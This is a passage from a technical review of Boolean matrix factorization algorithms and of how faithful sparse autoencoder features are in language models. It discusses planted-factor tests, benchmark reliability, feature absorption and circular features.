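No fast algorithm can guarantee the best Boolean factorization, but researchers can check whether an algorithm finds factors they planted. They choose a 0/1 code and dictionary, combine them with OR, change some cells at random, and see how much of the original the algorithm recovers.

### GreConD: building one concept at a time

Vychodil and Belohlavek introduced the greedy algorithm GreConD in *Discovery of optimal factors in binary data* (2010). Instead of listing all the formal concepts first, it builds each one when it needs it:

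1. For each unit, find the tokens that have it and then all the units those tokens share. This gives a rectangle of ones. Keep the rectangle that covers the most uncovered ones.
2. Try adding each remaining unit to the chosen rectangle, which usually removes some tokens. Keep the best addition, and stop when no addition covers more uncovered ones.
3. Record the rectangle as a factor, mark its ones as covered, and start again until every one in the table is covered.

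On the earlier table with rows 110, 111 and 011, units a and c tie in the first round because starting from either covers four ones, and GreConD takes a. Adding c would leave only t2 and cover three ones, so the first factor is {t1, t2} with {a, b}. In the second round, starting from c covers the three remaining ones and gives the other factor, {t2, t3} with {b, c}.

GreConD's greedy choice can produce more factors than necessary. Suppose two tokens have the row 1110 and two others have the row 0111. One factor for each kind of row is enough, and each would cover a rectangle of six ones. But the two middle units are on for all four tokens, so they form a rectangle of eight ones. GreConD takes that rectangle first and then still needs a factor for each kind of row, making three in total. The extra factor isn't needed to rebuild the table, but it may still be useful. If the middle units encode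 "dog" and the outer ones encode two breeds, the extra factor is the general "dog" feature, which an SAE with an L1 penalty tends to lose.

Missing 1s are a bigger problem, because GreConD's factors cannot cover a 0 in the data. If noise flips 20 percent of cells, the chance that a planted block of 10 tokens and 10 units stays intact is about 2 in 10 billion. GreConD then has to cover the block's remaining 1s with smaller factors.

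### OrMachine: sampling the factors

The OrMachine of Rukat and colleagues treats the table as a noisy copy of a Boolean product. Each cell matches the product with the same probability q, which the algorithm estimates along with the factors. It uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one entry in the factors with a probability that depends on the current values of all the others.

To decide whether a factor is on for a token, OrMachine looks only at the factor's units that no other active factor covers. The remaining units will be 1 in the rebuilt row either way, so they provide no evidence. Suppose n₁ of the relevant units are 1 in the table and n₀ are 0. If the factor was equally likely to be on or off beforehand, the odds that it is on are

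(q / (1 − q))^(n₁ − n₀).

For example, let q be 0.9 and consider the factor {b, c} in the small table, with the factor {a, b} already on for t1 and t2. For those two, only unit c matters. It is 0 for t1, so the odds are 9 to 1 against {b, c}, and 1 for t2, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour. For t3 both b and c count, so the odds are 81 to 1 in favour.

OrMachine redraws the dictionary in the same way, with the roles of tokens and units swapped. After each sweep, it sets q to the share of cells that the current product gets right. Averaging over many sweeps gives a probability for every entry, which the greedy method doesn't provide. When Rukat and colleagues used OrMachine to fill in missing cells, its wrong predictions tended to have probabilities near one half, so a user could often tell which predictions to distrust.

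OrMachine can also handle large datasets. One sweep through a table of 1.3 million mouse brain cells and 11,000 genes took about five minutes on 24 processor cores, though the model had only two factors.

### ELBMF: gradient descent with a pull towards 0 and 1

Dalleiger and Vreeken (2023), in *Efficiently Factorizing Boolean Matrices using Proximal Gradient Descent*, let the entries of the code and dictionary take any nonnegative value during the search. Their method, ELBMF, minimizes the squared difference between the table T and the ordinary product ZD, plus a penalty on every entry x of Z and D:

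min( κ|x| + λx², κ|x − 1| + λ(x − 1)² )

The constants κ and λ set the strength of the penalty, which is zero at 0 and 1 and peaks halfway between them. After each gradient step on the squared error, ELBMF moves every entry towards the nearer of 0 and 1. If κ is zero, an entry x of at most one half becomes x/(1 + λ), and a larger one becomes (x + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, 0.3 becomes 0.15 and 0.8 becomes 0.9.

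λ starts small and grows, because a large λ at the start would fix the entries before the search had found anything useful. On a 400 × 300 table, raising λ by 5 percent per iteration gave almost Boolean factors after about 250 iterations. With a constant λ, the entries were still far from Boolean after 1,000 iterations.

ELBMF uses ordinary addition during the search, which biases it against overlapping factors, even though overlap is the main thing that distinguishes OR from addition. On the small table, the two correct factors add up to 2 in the middle cell, which adds 1 to the squared error although the Boolean reconstruction is perfect.

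### How well the methods recover planted factors

Wagala and colleagues tested their own Gibbs sampler, BBMF, which differs from OrMachine mainly in allowing separate rates for false 1s and missing 1s. *A Joint Bayesian Boolean Matrix Factorization* (Wagala, Samur and Parmigiani, 2026) extends BBMF to two tables that share a dictionary. Both papers compare their methods with Asso, an older greedy method that builds candidate factors from units that tend to be on together. The first paper also includes GreConD+, a version of GreConD that can tolerate some 0s inside a factor.

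| Experiment | Table | Planted factors | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rukat and colleagues, OrMachine | 1,000 × 1,000 | 5 | 5 to 50% of cells flipped | almost perfect reconstruction up to 35% |
| Dalleiger and Vreeken, ELBMF | 40 × 30 | 5, not overlapping | up to 50% chance of setting a cell to 1 | recall stays high; GreConD's falls from 10% noise |
| Wagala and colleagues, BBMF | 70 × 44 | 4 | 20% flipped | 3.9% of cells wrong; Asso 9.5%, GreConD+ 16.6% |
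| Wagala and colleagues, joint model | two of 62 × 44 | 4 | 10% flipped | 0.5 to 5.1% wrong; Asso 0.2 to 6.7% |

OrMachine's tolerance of 35 percent noise depends on the size of the factors. For five random factors to make half the cells 1, each must include about 36 percent of the rows and columns. By a rough calculation, about 200 units then provide evidence about whether a given factor is on for a given token. If 35 percent of those cells are wrong, a majority vote among them is still almost never wrong, whereas a vote among five units would be wrong 24 percent of the time. A feature that involves only a few units would therefore be much harder to recover.

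A method can have low reconstruction error without having found anything. In another test, 70 percent of the cells in the original table were expected to be 1. With half the cells flipped, the data contained no information about the factors, yet OrMachine's error was only about 30 percent, roughly the same as predicting 1 everywhere would give.

The ELBMF experiment cannot reveal a bias against overlap, because Dalleiger and Vreeken planted blocks that never overlap, so OR and ordinary addition give the same table. They also measured recall, the share of ones that the reconstruction covers, rather than comparing the factors themselves. OrMachine had low recall on clean tables and improved as noise increased. This may be partly because their noise only adds ones, whereas OrMachine assumes that zeros and ones are equally likely to be flipped.

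The only autoencoder in that comparison, BINAPS, has Boolean weights. On noise-free data, it was the only method that failed to recover the blocks accurately. A table with 40 rows gives an autoencoder very little to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about how an encoder-based method would do on millions of tokens.

Wagala and colleagues provide the most direct test of recovery because they match each estimated factor to a planted one and compare the units in the two. Most of BBMF's factors were close matches, while Asso blended several factors and GreConD+ split single factors across several estimates. GreConD+ missed 499 ones and added only 12 false ones, as one would expect from a method that tends to avoid including zeros. BBMF had some advantage because it started from Asso's solution. It also performed best in a second experiment, but the planted factors there were a sample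 from BBMF's own fit to real data.

Results from Wagala and colleagues suggest that BMF factors can be as unstable as SAE latents. When they ran Asso separately on pairs of tables with the same planted dictionary, many of the matched factors had only moderate or low overlap. Asso still got fewer cells wrong than the joint model on one simple table (0.2 percent against 1.2 percent).

The choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of model. Dedieu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation*, study a version of the OR model in which an active factor switches on each of its units only with some probability. They report that passing messages between the variables solves binary factorization problems on which mean-field variational inference, a standard approximation, fails badly. They also criticize encoders that compute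 the whole code in one pass, because these switch on every factor consistent with the data instead of the smallest sufficient set. For example, if units a, b and c are all on and the patterns are {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}, such an encoder would switch on all three patterns, though the first two are enough. An SAE's one-step encoder has a similar limitation.

### Cancer data with partly known answers

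Real data rarely come with known factors, but medical data sometimes have labels that can be hidden from the algorithm and then compared with the factors it finds. Dalleiger and Vreeken ran ELBMF on the expression levels of 20,530 genes in 10,459 patients with 33 types of cancer. They set a gene to 1 if its standardized level was in the top 5 percent, much as one might threshold a neuron's activation. With 33 factors, the factors matched the cancer types almost one-to-one. One factor linked thyroid cancer patients to 356 genes, and genes involved in making thyroid hormone were strongly over-represented among them.

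This is good evidence that thresholding real-valued data can preserve important categories. However, choosing 33 factors contributed somewhat to the match. Cancer types are also mutually exclusive, while a token usually has many features at once.

Wagala and colleagues applied BBMF to a table showing which of 44 chromosome arms had extra copies in each of 62 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In a well-known form of the disease, patients have extra copies of chromosomes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 15, 19 and 21, and these chromosomes were prominent in the results. However, no single factor isolated this pattern. All four factors contained both arms of chromosomes 3 and 19, while chromosome 7 appeared in only one factor and chromosomes 5 and 9 only in another.

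Repeating the shared arms in every factor resembles feature absorption in an SAE. A separate factor for the common core would describe the disease more naturally, but that would require a fifth factor, and the model had only four.

The joint model used samples from the same patients at diagnosis and relapse, again with four factors. Both arms of chromosome 5 now appeared in all four factors instead of one. The relapse data may explain this change, but the change is still a reason to be cautious about reading biological meaning into which factor contains which arm.

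### Factors in the wiring of a neural network

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) uses BMF to look for a simpler causal model inside a network. It factorizes a causal graph over neurons rather than a table of activations. The graph is represented as a square 0/1 matrix with one row and one column per neuron, and a 1 wherever one neuron directly affects another. Each factor pairs a set of sending neurons with a set of receiving neurons. On a given input, the factor's value is computed from the senders and used to help predict the receivers. This value is a real number, so the method keeps graded strengths even though the connections are Boolean.

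The method, UCAD, learns the graph and its factors together by fitting the activations. It looks for solutions in which every factor has at least one sender and one receiver that belong to no other factor, which makes the factorization unique. In 13 synthetic settings with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because in six of the settings the correlation was still 0.64 to 0.70 after a random rotation had mixed the true factors.

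Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to tell whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. They then used UCAD to look for three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, the best matches scored 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Unrelated properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14.

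The result for even numbers is convincing, but the result for divisibility by 3 is not. Every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3, so the two properties have a correlation of 0.63. A factor that tracks only the network's final answer, with a correlation of 0.55, would have a correlation of about 0.35 with divisibility by 3. The observed correlation of 0.32 therefore doesn't show that the network represents divisibility by 3 separately. Saulus and colleagues leave intervening on the factors and testing larger models, such as language models, to future work.

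### Reading Boolean formulas from weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, recover features from a network's weights without using activations. In their main example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons learns a formula of eight pairs, such as "x₃ and x₁₁, or x₉ and x₁₃, or …", with each input in exactly one pair.

After training, among the neurons that push the output towards "true", the two inputs in a pair have positive weights to nearly the same set. For x₃ and x₁₁, this set has six neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and subtracts a threshold, so it responds strongly only when both members of a pair are on. The sets for different pairs overlap, and one neuron is in four of them. The network is therefore polysemantic, even though it has enough neurons to give each pair its own.

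Neurons that push the output towards "false" have weights of opposite sign for the two inputs in a pair. Adler and colleagues therefore took the absolute value of every weight and matched each input to the other input with the most similar weights. They tried this on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. When the network had enough data to learn the formula well, the matching almost always recovered every pair.

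This is similar in structure to BMF, though it is a different method. In a table that marks positive weights with ones, each pair of inputs and its set of neurons would form a rectangle of ones. The matching procedure relies on knowing what the inputs mean and that the formula consists of pairs. Neither is known for a middle layer in a language model, where the input features are unknown.

### The missing direct test

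None of these studies applies BMF to a language model's activations or to the support of an SAE. They offer theory, successes in other fields and analogies from small networks, but no direct evidence on whether BMF finds a language model's features better than an SAE does.

A fair test would need known features. Networks like those of Adler and colleagues would be a good start, because their features are known but training determines how the network stores them. OR roughly suits these networks, since a neuron used for four pairs activates when any of them is present. But x₃ and x₄, which belong to different pairs, also activate two neurons when they are on together. This interference is systematic, unlike the random flips in the planted tests, which are also unrealistic for SAE support. With 32 of 32,768 latents on, flipping 1 percent of cells would add about 330 false 1s per token, ten times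 the number of true 1s.

The researcher should fix the threshold rule before seeing any results, because different thresholds can produce different factors from the same activations. Factoring graded tables would help check how much information thresholding loses, and *Discovery of factors in matrices with grades* (Belohlavek and Vychodil, 2013) gives a greedy algorithm for this. BMF and the SAE should also have the same number of factors and a similar number active per token, since either method can reduce its error by using more factors in total or per token.

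The last requirement is a way to put the factors back into the model, since a Boolean product cannot replace a real-valued activation. One solution is to keep the BMF code and use regression to fit a real-valued vector for each factor. The researcher could do the same with an SAE's code after replacing every positive strength with 1. Comparing these two reconstructions would show which method chose better factors, and comparing the binarized SAE's reconstruction with the original SAE's would show how much the strengths contribute.

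## How faithful sparse autoencoder features are

Researchers have tested SAEs on language models far more than they have tested any discrete method. A discrete method has to beat the SAEs' successful results, and it might do better where SAEs have failed.

### What the tests measure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the standard suite of SAE tests, report the result of substituting an SAE's reconstruction for the activation as the loss recovered:

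(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the network's normal loss at predicting the next token, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged. If the three losses are 3, 3.2 and 10, the score is 0.97, even though the reconstruction lowers the probability that the network gives to the correct token by about 18 percent (as a geometric average). The score is high partly because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much.

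Other tests examine the latents themselves:

- **Sparse probing** selects the k latents whose activations differ most between texts with and without some concept, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier, such as one for professions that has also learned to use gender. It sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears.
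- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** zeroes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- **RAVEL** edits facts. It copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", which should make the network place Paris in Japan but still expect Parisians to speak French.

The suite also includes the interpretability score described earlier. All of these tests work equally well on a binary code with a real-valued dictionary.

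### Which tests are reliable

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran each test five times on one SAE with 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features and checked whether SAEs with better scores had dictionaries closer to the true directions. In the table, a difference between two single runs is reliable if rerunning the test would rarely produce one that large by chance.

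| Test | Score on the Gemma SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested separately |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | needs a real model |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.016 | needs real text |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
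| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued. TPP's correlation of 0.60 does not justify using it, because the correlation was higher, at 0.71, for features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn.

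Sparse probing is the best of these tests, but it stops distinguishing SAEs long before they are perfect. With 16 latents, almost every synthetic SAE classified single features with over 99 percent accuracy, although the average similarity between its directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics clearly separated the variants. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several of the other 27 metrics, each seed produced a different winner. Training one SAE and one binary code can therefore show a large difference between them but not a small one.

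### The strongest results for SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. At typical sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics, despite slightly worse reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so its first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own before later ones add detail. Two of the five wins, on SCR and TPP, are weak evidence after Chanin's audit, and the other three were on sparse probing, RAVEL and feature absorption. These gains came from changing the training objective while keeping graded latent strengths, so a discrete method should have to beat a Matryoshka SAE, not only a plain one.

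SAEs can also recover planted features almost perfectly under favourable conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them.

Three other designs failed on the same data, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a similarity above 0.8. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, while TopK limits it on each input. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit.

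When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. On/off codes would probably also miss rare features, because these contribute little to the reconstruction error whether or not their strengths vary.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the SAE weights fixed at random values. If high scores required learned features, these SAEs should have scored much lower than fully trained ones.

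The closest match to fully trained SAEs came from SAEs whose dictionary directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

These SAEs could still learn a great deal under this restriction. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

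SAEs with completely fixed directions are a better test. They explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained SAE of the same design, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But both scored 0.70 on sparse probing with one latent. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. Sparse probing can therefore rank SAEs fairly well, but an SAE with random directions can still score high on it.

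In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were often about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. In a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, accuracy was close to chance.

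The random control network may yield easily described latents because it still gives the same token a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find latents for single words such as "papers". Multiplying by random weights also preserves sparse structure in the input. If x = Dz for some sparse code z, then Wx = (WD)z, which has the same code and a different dictionary.

Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Some of the broader latents still had accurate descriptions. The average interpretability scores did not reflect this difference, so they are poor evidence that SAEs capture something the network has learned, even though SAEs on trained models seem to do so.

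Binary codes would have the same weakness, because an on/off entry for the word "papers" is as easy to describe as a sparse autoencoder feature for that word. Researchers who report interpretability scores for a binary code should also run the same method on a random network.

### Detecting harmful requests

In an influential Google DeepMind study, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE latents to ignore accidental patterns in its training data and therefore classify unfamiliar requests more accurately.

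The classifiers' training set contained 4,046 requests, some with jailbreaks, which are text designed to get around a model's refusals. The final test used 3,850 requests from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. An ordinary linear classifier on the raw activations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9 percent of the time, even on the test data.

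No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this does not really test whether SAEs find a model's concepts. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because harmful intent as the datasets define it may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that harmful intent is the sort of thing people need SAEs to find, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs have missed the right concepts.

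One of the team's results avoids this objection. They trained a linear classifier on the SAE's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. On unfamiliar requests it scored 0.048 lower than the classifier on the raw activations, but on the training data it scored only 0.0009 lower. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered for this task. A binary code of the same size would probably discard more, since it can produce fewer different reconstructions.

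SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed such problems before the comparison, which probably helped the linear classifier too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression on raw activations, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Adding the SAE classifiers to a set of other classifiers gave no consistent improvement, and simpler methods could also find flaws in datasets. SAEs have also performed poorly at steering, where a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations. Chanin cites work in which prompting the model worked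 better.

DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on SAEs because of all this evidence, including its own experiment. It still considers SAEs useful for exploring a model or dataset.

### Latents that fire too often or too weakly

Smith and colleagues also describe latents that fire on more than about 10 percent of tokens and often make no sense. A limit on the average number of active latents does little to prevent them, because one latent that fires on half of all tokens counts as much toward that limit as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

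The usual interpretability score hides uninterpretable latents that fire often, because it counts every latent equally. An SAE could have thousands of latents for specific word pairs and a small group of very active, uninterpretable latents that do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, even though most of its reconstruction of a given token would come from latents that can't be interpreted. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it fires. They also tried an extra penalty on frequent firing, which removed most of these latents and made reconstruction slightly worse, but the penalty may only have split them into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret.

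An on/off code can still do this sort of reconstruction, but less accurately. If a latent's strength is normally distributed, a single on/off entry can capture 64 percent of its variance. Entries that are on half the time could therefore improve a binary code's reconstruction, unless a strict sparsity limit prevents them.

Smith and colleagues list hard-to-interpret weak activations among the main flaws of SAEs. On/off codes have a better chance of avoiding this flaw because training can't use a binary entry for small corrections. This may make entries fire in fewer irrelevant contexts, but it could also make them fire at full strength where an SAE latent would have fired weakly, which would be no easier to interpret.

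### Feature splitting and absorption

In the earlier example, a "dog" latent stopped firing on labradors (absorption) or was replaced by one latent per breed (splitting). Both also occur in SAEs trained on real language models.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature splitting and absorption by asking language models for the first letter of a word. The correct answer is known for every word, and a linear classifier can read the letter from the activations. One Gemma Scope SAE split the feature for "starts with L" into separate latents for capital "L" and small "l". This splitting is fairly harmless because both latents are easy to identify.

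Another SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction had a similarity of 0.12 with the linear classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues then switched off the "short" latent, and the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. Switching it off had little effect if they first removed the S component from the latent's direction. So the model was using the S information, but the SAE had stored it in a latent that appeared to be about something else. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones with different widths and sparsity levels.

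To measure splitting, researchers find the best latent for a letter and add others one at a time. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows the same procedure and counts a split when an extra latent raises the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03. The absorption rate counts words that the linear classifier gets right but the letter's main latents miss while another latent supplies the letter's direction. SAEBench also measures partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires but more weakly (*Feature Hedging*, 2025).

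A small experiment by Chanin and colleagues suggests that on/off codes would not prevent absorption. They created four perpendicular features that always had strength 1 when present, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that feature 1, present on 5 percent of inputs, occurred only with feature 0, present on 25 percent. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The features were already on or off, so varying strengths could not have caused the absorption.

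The cause is sparsity, as with the dogs and labradors, and a binary code may face even more pressure to absorb:

| Dictionary | Average number of active entries | Average L1 penalty in an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| feature 0 and feature 1 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| feature 0 and the sum of both | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly. In an SAE, the combined latent needs a strength of 1.41, so absorption lowers the L1 penalty by only 10 percent. A binary entry can store the extra length in its vector, so absorption lowers a penalty on the number of active entries by 17 percent. If the number of active entries is fixed instead, absorption frees one to represent something else.

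Dropping the sparsity penalty wouldn't resolve absorption, because a binary code can represent nested features in more than one way. Allowing more active entries may be a better remedy, as Peng and colleagues' results on word prefixes suggest, but no sparsity level eliminated absorption in the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested.

### Whether latents form meaningful hierarchies

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for general and specific concepts across whole SAEs. They trained six designs on image representations from three models, including the image features of Gemma 4. For most designs, they then linked a specific latent to a general one if the general latent was usually active whenever the specific one was. A good hierarchy should satisfy several conditions:

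- The general latent responds to more varied images than the specific one, and the specific latents under it resemble each other.
- Whenever a specific latent fires, the general one does too, and usually at least as strongly.
- When the general latent fires, one of its specific latents often does as well.
- The strengths of the general and specific latents rise and fall together.

A plain TopK SAE did well on the first condition. On CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, about a third of the SAE's latents fitted into a hierarchy, and the groups mostly made sense. The latents did poorly on the conditions about strength, and general latents often fired without any of their specific ones. Grandien and colleagues call part of this problem soft absorption, in which both latents fire but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. Full absorption may be more common than their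 results suggest, because a general latent that rarely fires with a specific one isn't linked to it.

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. A Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct each image with several different numbers of active latents, produced a deeper one, with birds above chickens, and chickens above roosters, hens and eggs. It also grouped swimming pools and billiards under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions. Latents in a design with a built-in hierarchy fired more consistently, but the ones meant to be specific were often no more specific than the general ones.

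Binary codes would eliminate soft absorption by definition, since an active entry can't get weaker. This could make a binary code look better than it is, because its general entries would always be "at least as strong" as the specific ones when both were on. The correlation between their strengths would be undefined, because the specific entries would never vary in strength when on. A binary code might also turn soft absorption into full absorption by switching the general entry off. A fair comparison with an SAE would therefore check how often the general entry is on when the specific one is, using concept pairs chosen in advance.

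## Whether a feature's strength carries information

All the discrete methods assume that only a feature's presence matters, not its strength. A rough calculation shows how much information this could discard. If an SAE has 16,384 latents and activates 32 of them on each token, there are about 2³³⁰ ways to choose the 32, so the choice alone can carry up to 330 bits. Recording each strength at one of 256 levels takes 8 bits, so the 32 strengths add another 256 bits and bring the total to 586.

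A binary code of the same size with 32 entries on can carry only the 330 bits. It could make up the difference in three ways:

- It could activate about 63 entries per token.
- It could keep 32 active but have 256 times as many to choose from, about 4.2 million, as if every latent had a separate entry for each level of strength.
- It could let some entries fire densely. An entry that is on for half of all tokens carries up to one bit per token, as much as about 49 entries that are each on for one token in 512. So 256 extra entries of this kind would be enough.

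Adding 256 dense entries takes far less room than adding over 4 million sparse ones, but the dense entries could be as hard to interpret as the frequently firing SAE latents that Smith and colleagues describe.

These figures are upper limits. Latents partly predict one another, so the choice of latents carries less than 330 bits, and the network may not use much of the information in an 8-bit strength. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that a full explanation of a feature must either account for how strongly it fires or show that the strength doesn't matter. The researchers explored this by gradually forcing every unit in their networks to take only two values. Networks with more nonzero weights generally performed better under this constraint, although having fewer nonzero weights had made the circuits smaller and easier to understand.

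### Circles and counting

Strength matters most clearly when a feature has more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Its examples are latitude and longitude, which could vary independently, and dog breeds, which exclude one another. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

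"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for irreducible features by grouping SAE dictionary entries that point in similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the rebuilt activations lay in order around a circle: days of the week in one group, months in another, and years of the 20th century in the third.

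Engels and colleagues then asked two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

An SAE can reproduce every point on a circle exactly using three directions 120 degrees apart, with at most two active at a time, because their strengths determine the position. A binary factorization with one active entry at a time needs 32 directions to keep the error below a tenth of the radius.

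Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has a fixed line width, the model must count the characters in the current line to predict where the line will break. Ten features from an SAE-like dictionary track this count. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and its strength rises and falls smoothly across the range. Two or three are active at a time, and interpolating between them according to their strengths reproduces the average activations for 150 counts. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. Changing only this six-dimensional part of the activation changed where the model broke the line.

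If features are only on or off, ten ranges can divide the 150 character counts into at most 21 stretches, which average about seven characters each. This may lose less information than it seems to, because the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to estimate the count had a typical error of five characters. But the ranges get wider as the count grows, so the loss would be greater on long lines.

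How much a binary code loses on a curve also depends on how the SAE divides the curve among its latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the word manifold for a curve or surface of this kind and distinguish three cases:

| Case | Which latents fire | What remains without strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | the same small group everywhere on the curve | only that the concept is present |
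| Shattering | a different latent on each stretch | the approximate position |
| Dilution | many overlapping latents, some selective and some not | part of the position |

On Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs fell into the dilution case. Some of the latents for years fired on years ending in the same digit, while others carried information about the decade. The latents' strengths varied smoothly with the year, as they did with the character counts.

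The on/off pattern was still a better guide than strength to which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperatures and compared five measures of how closely they were related. Two measures of which latents fire together separated the concepts most clearly, while the correlation between strengths failed to separate them. The test was small, with only nine latents, but BMF and FCA rely on this kind of on/off information. Bhalla and colleagues had to return to the real-valued activations to show the shape of each curve.

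### Whether a circle is one feature or several

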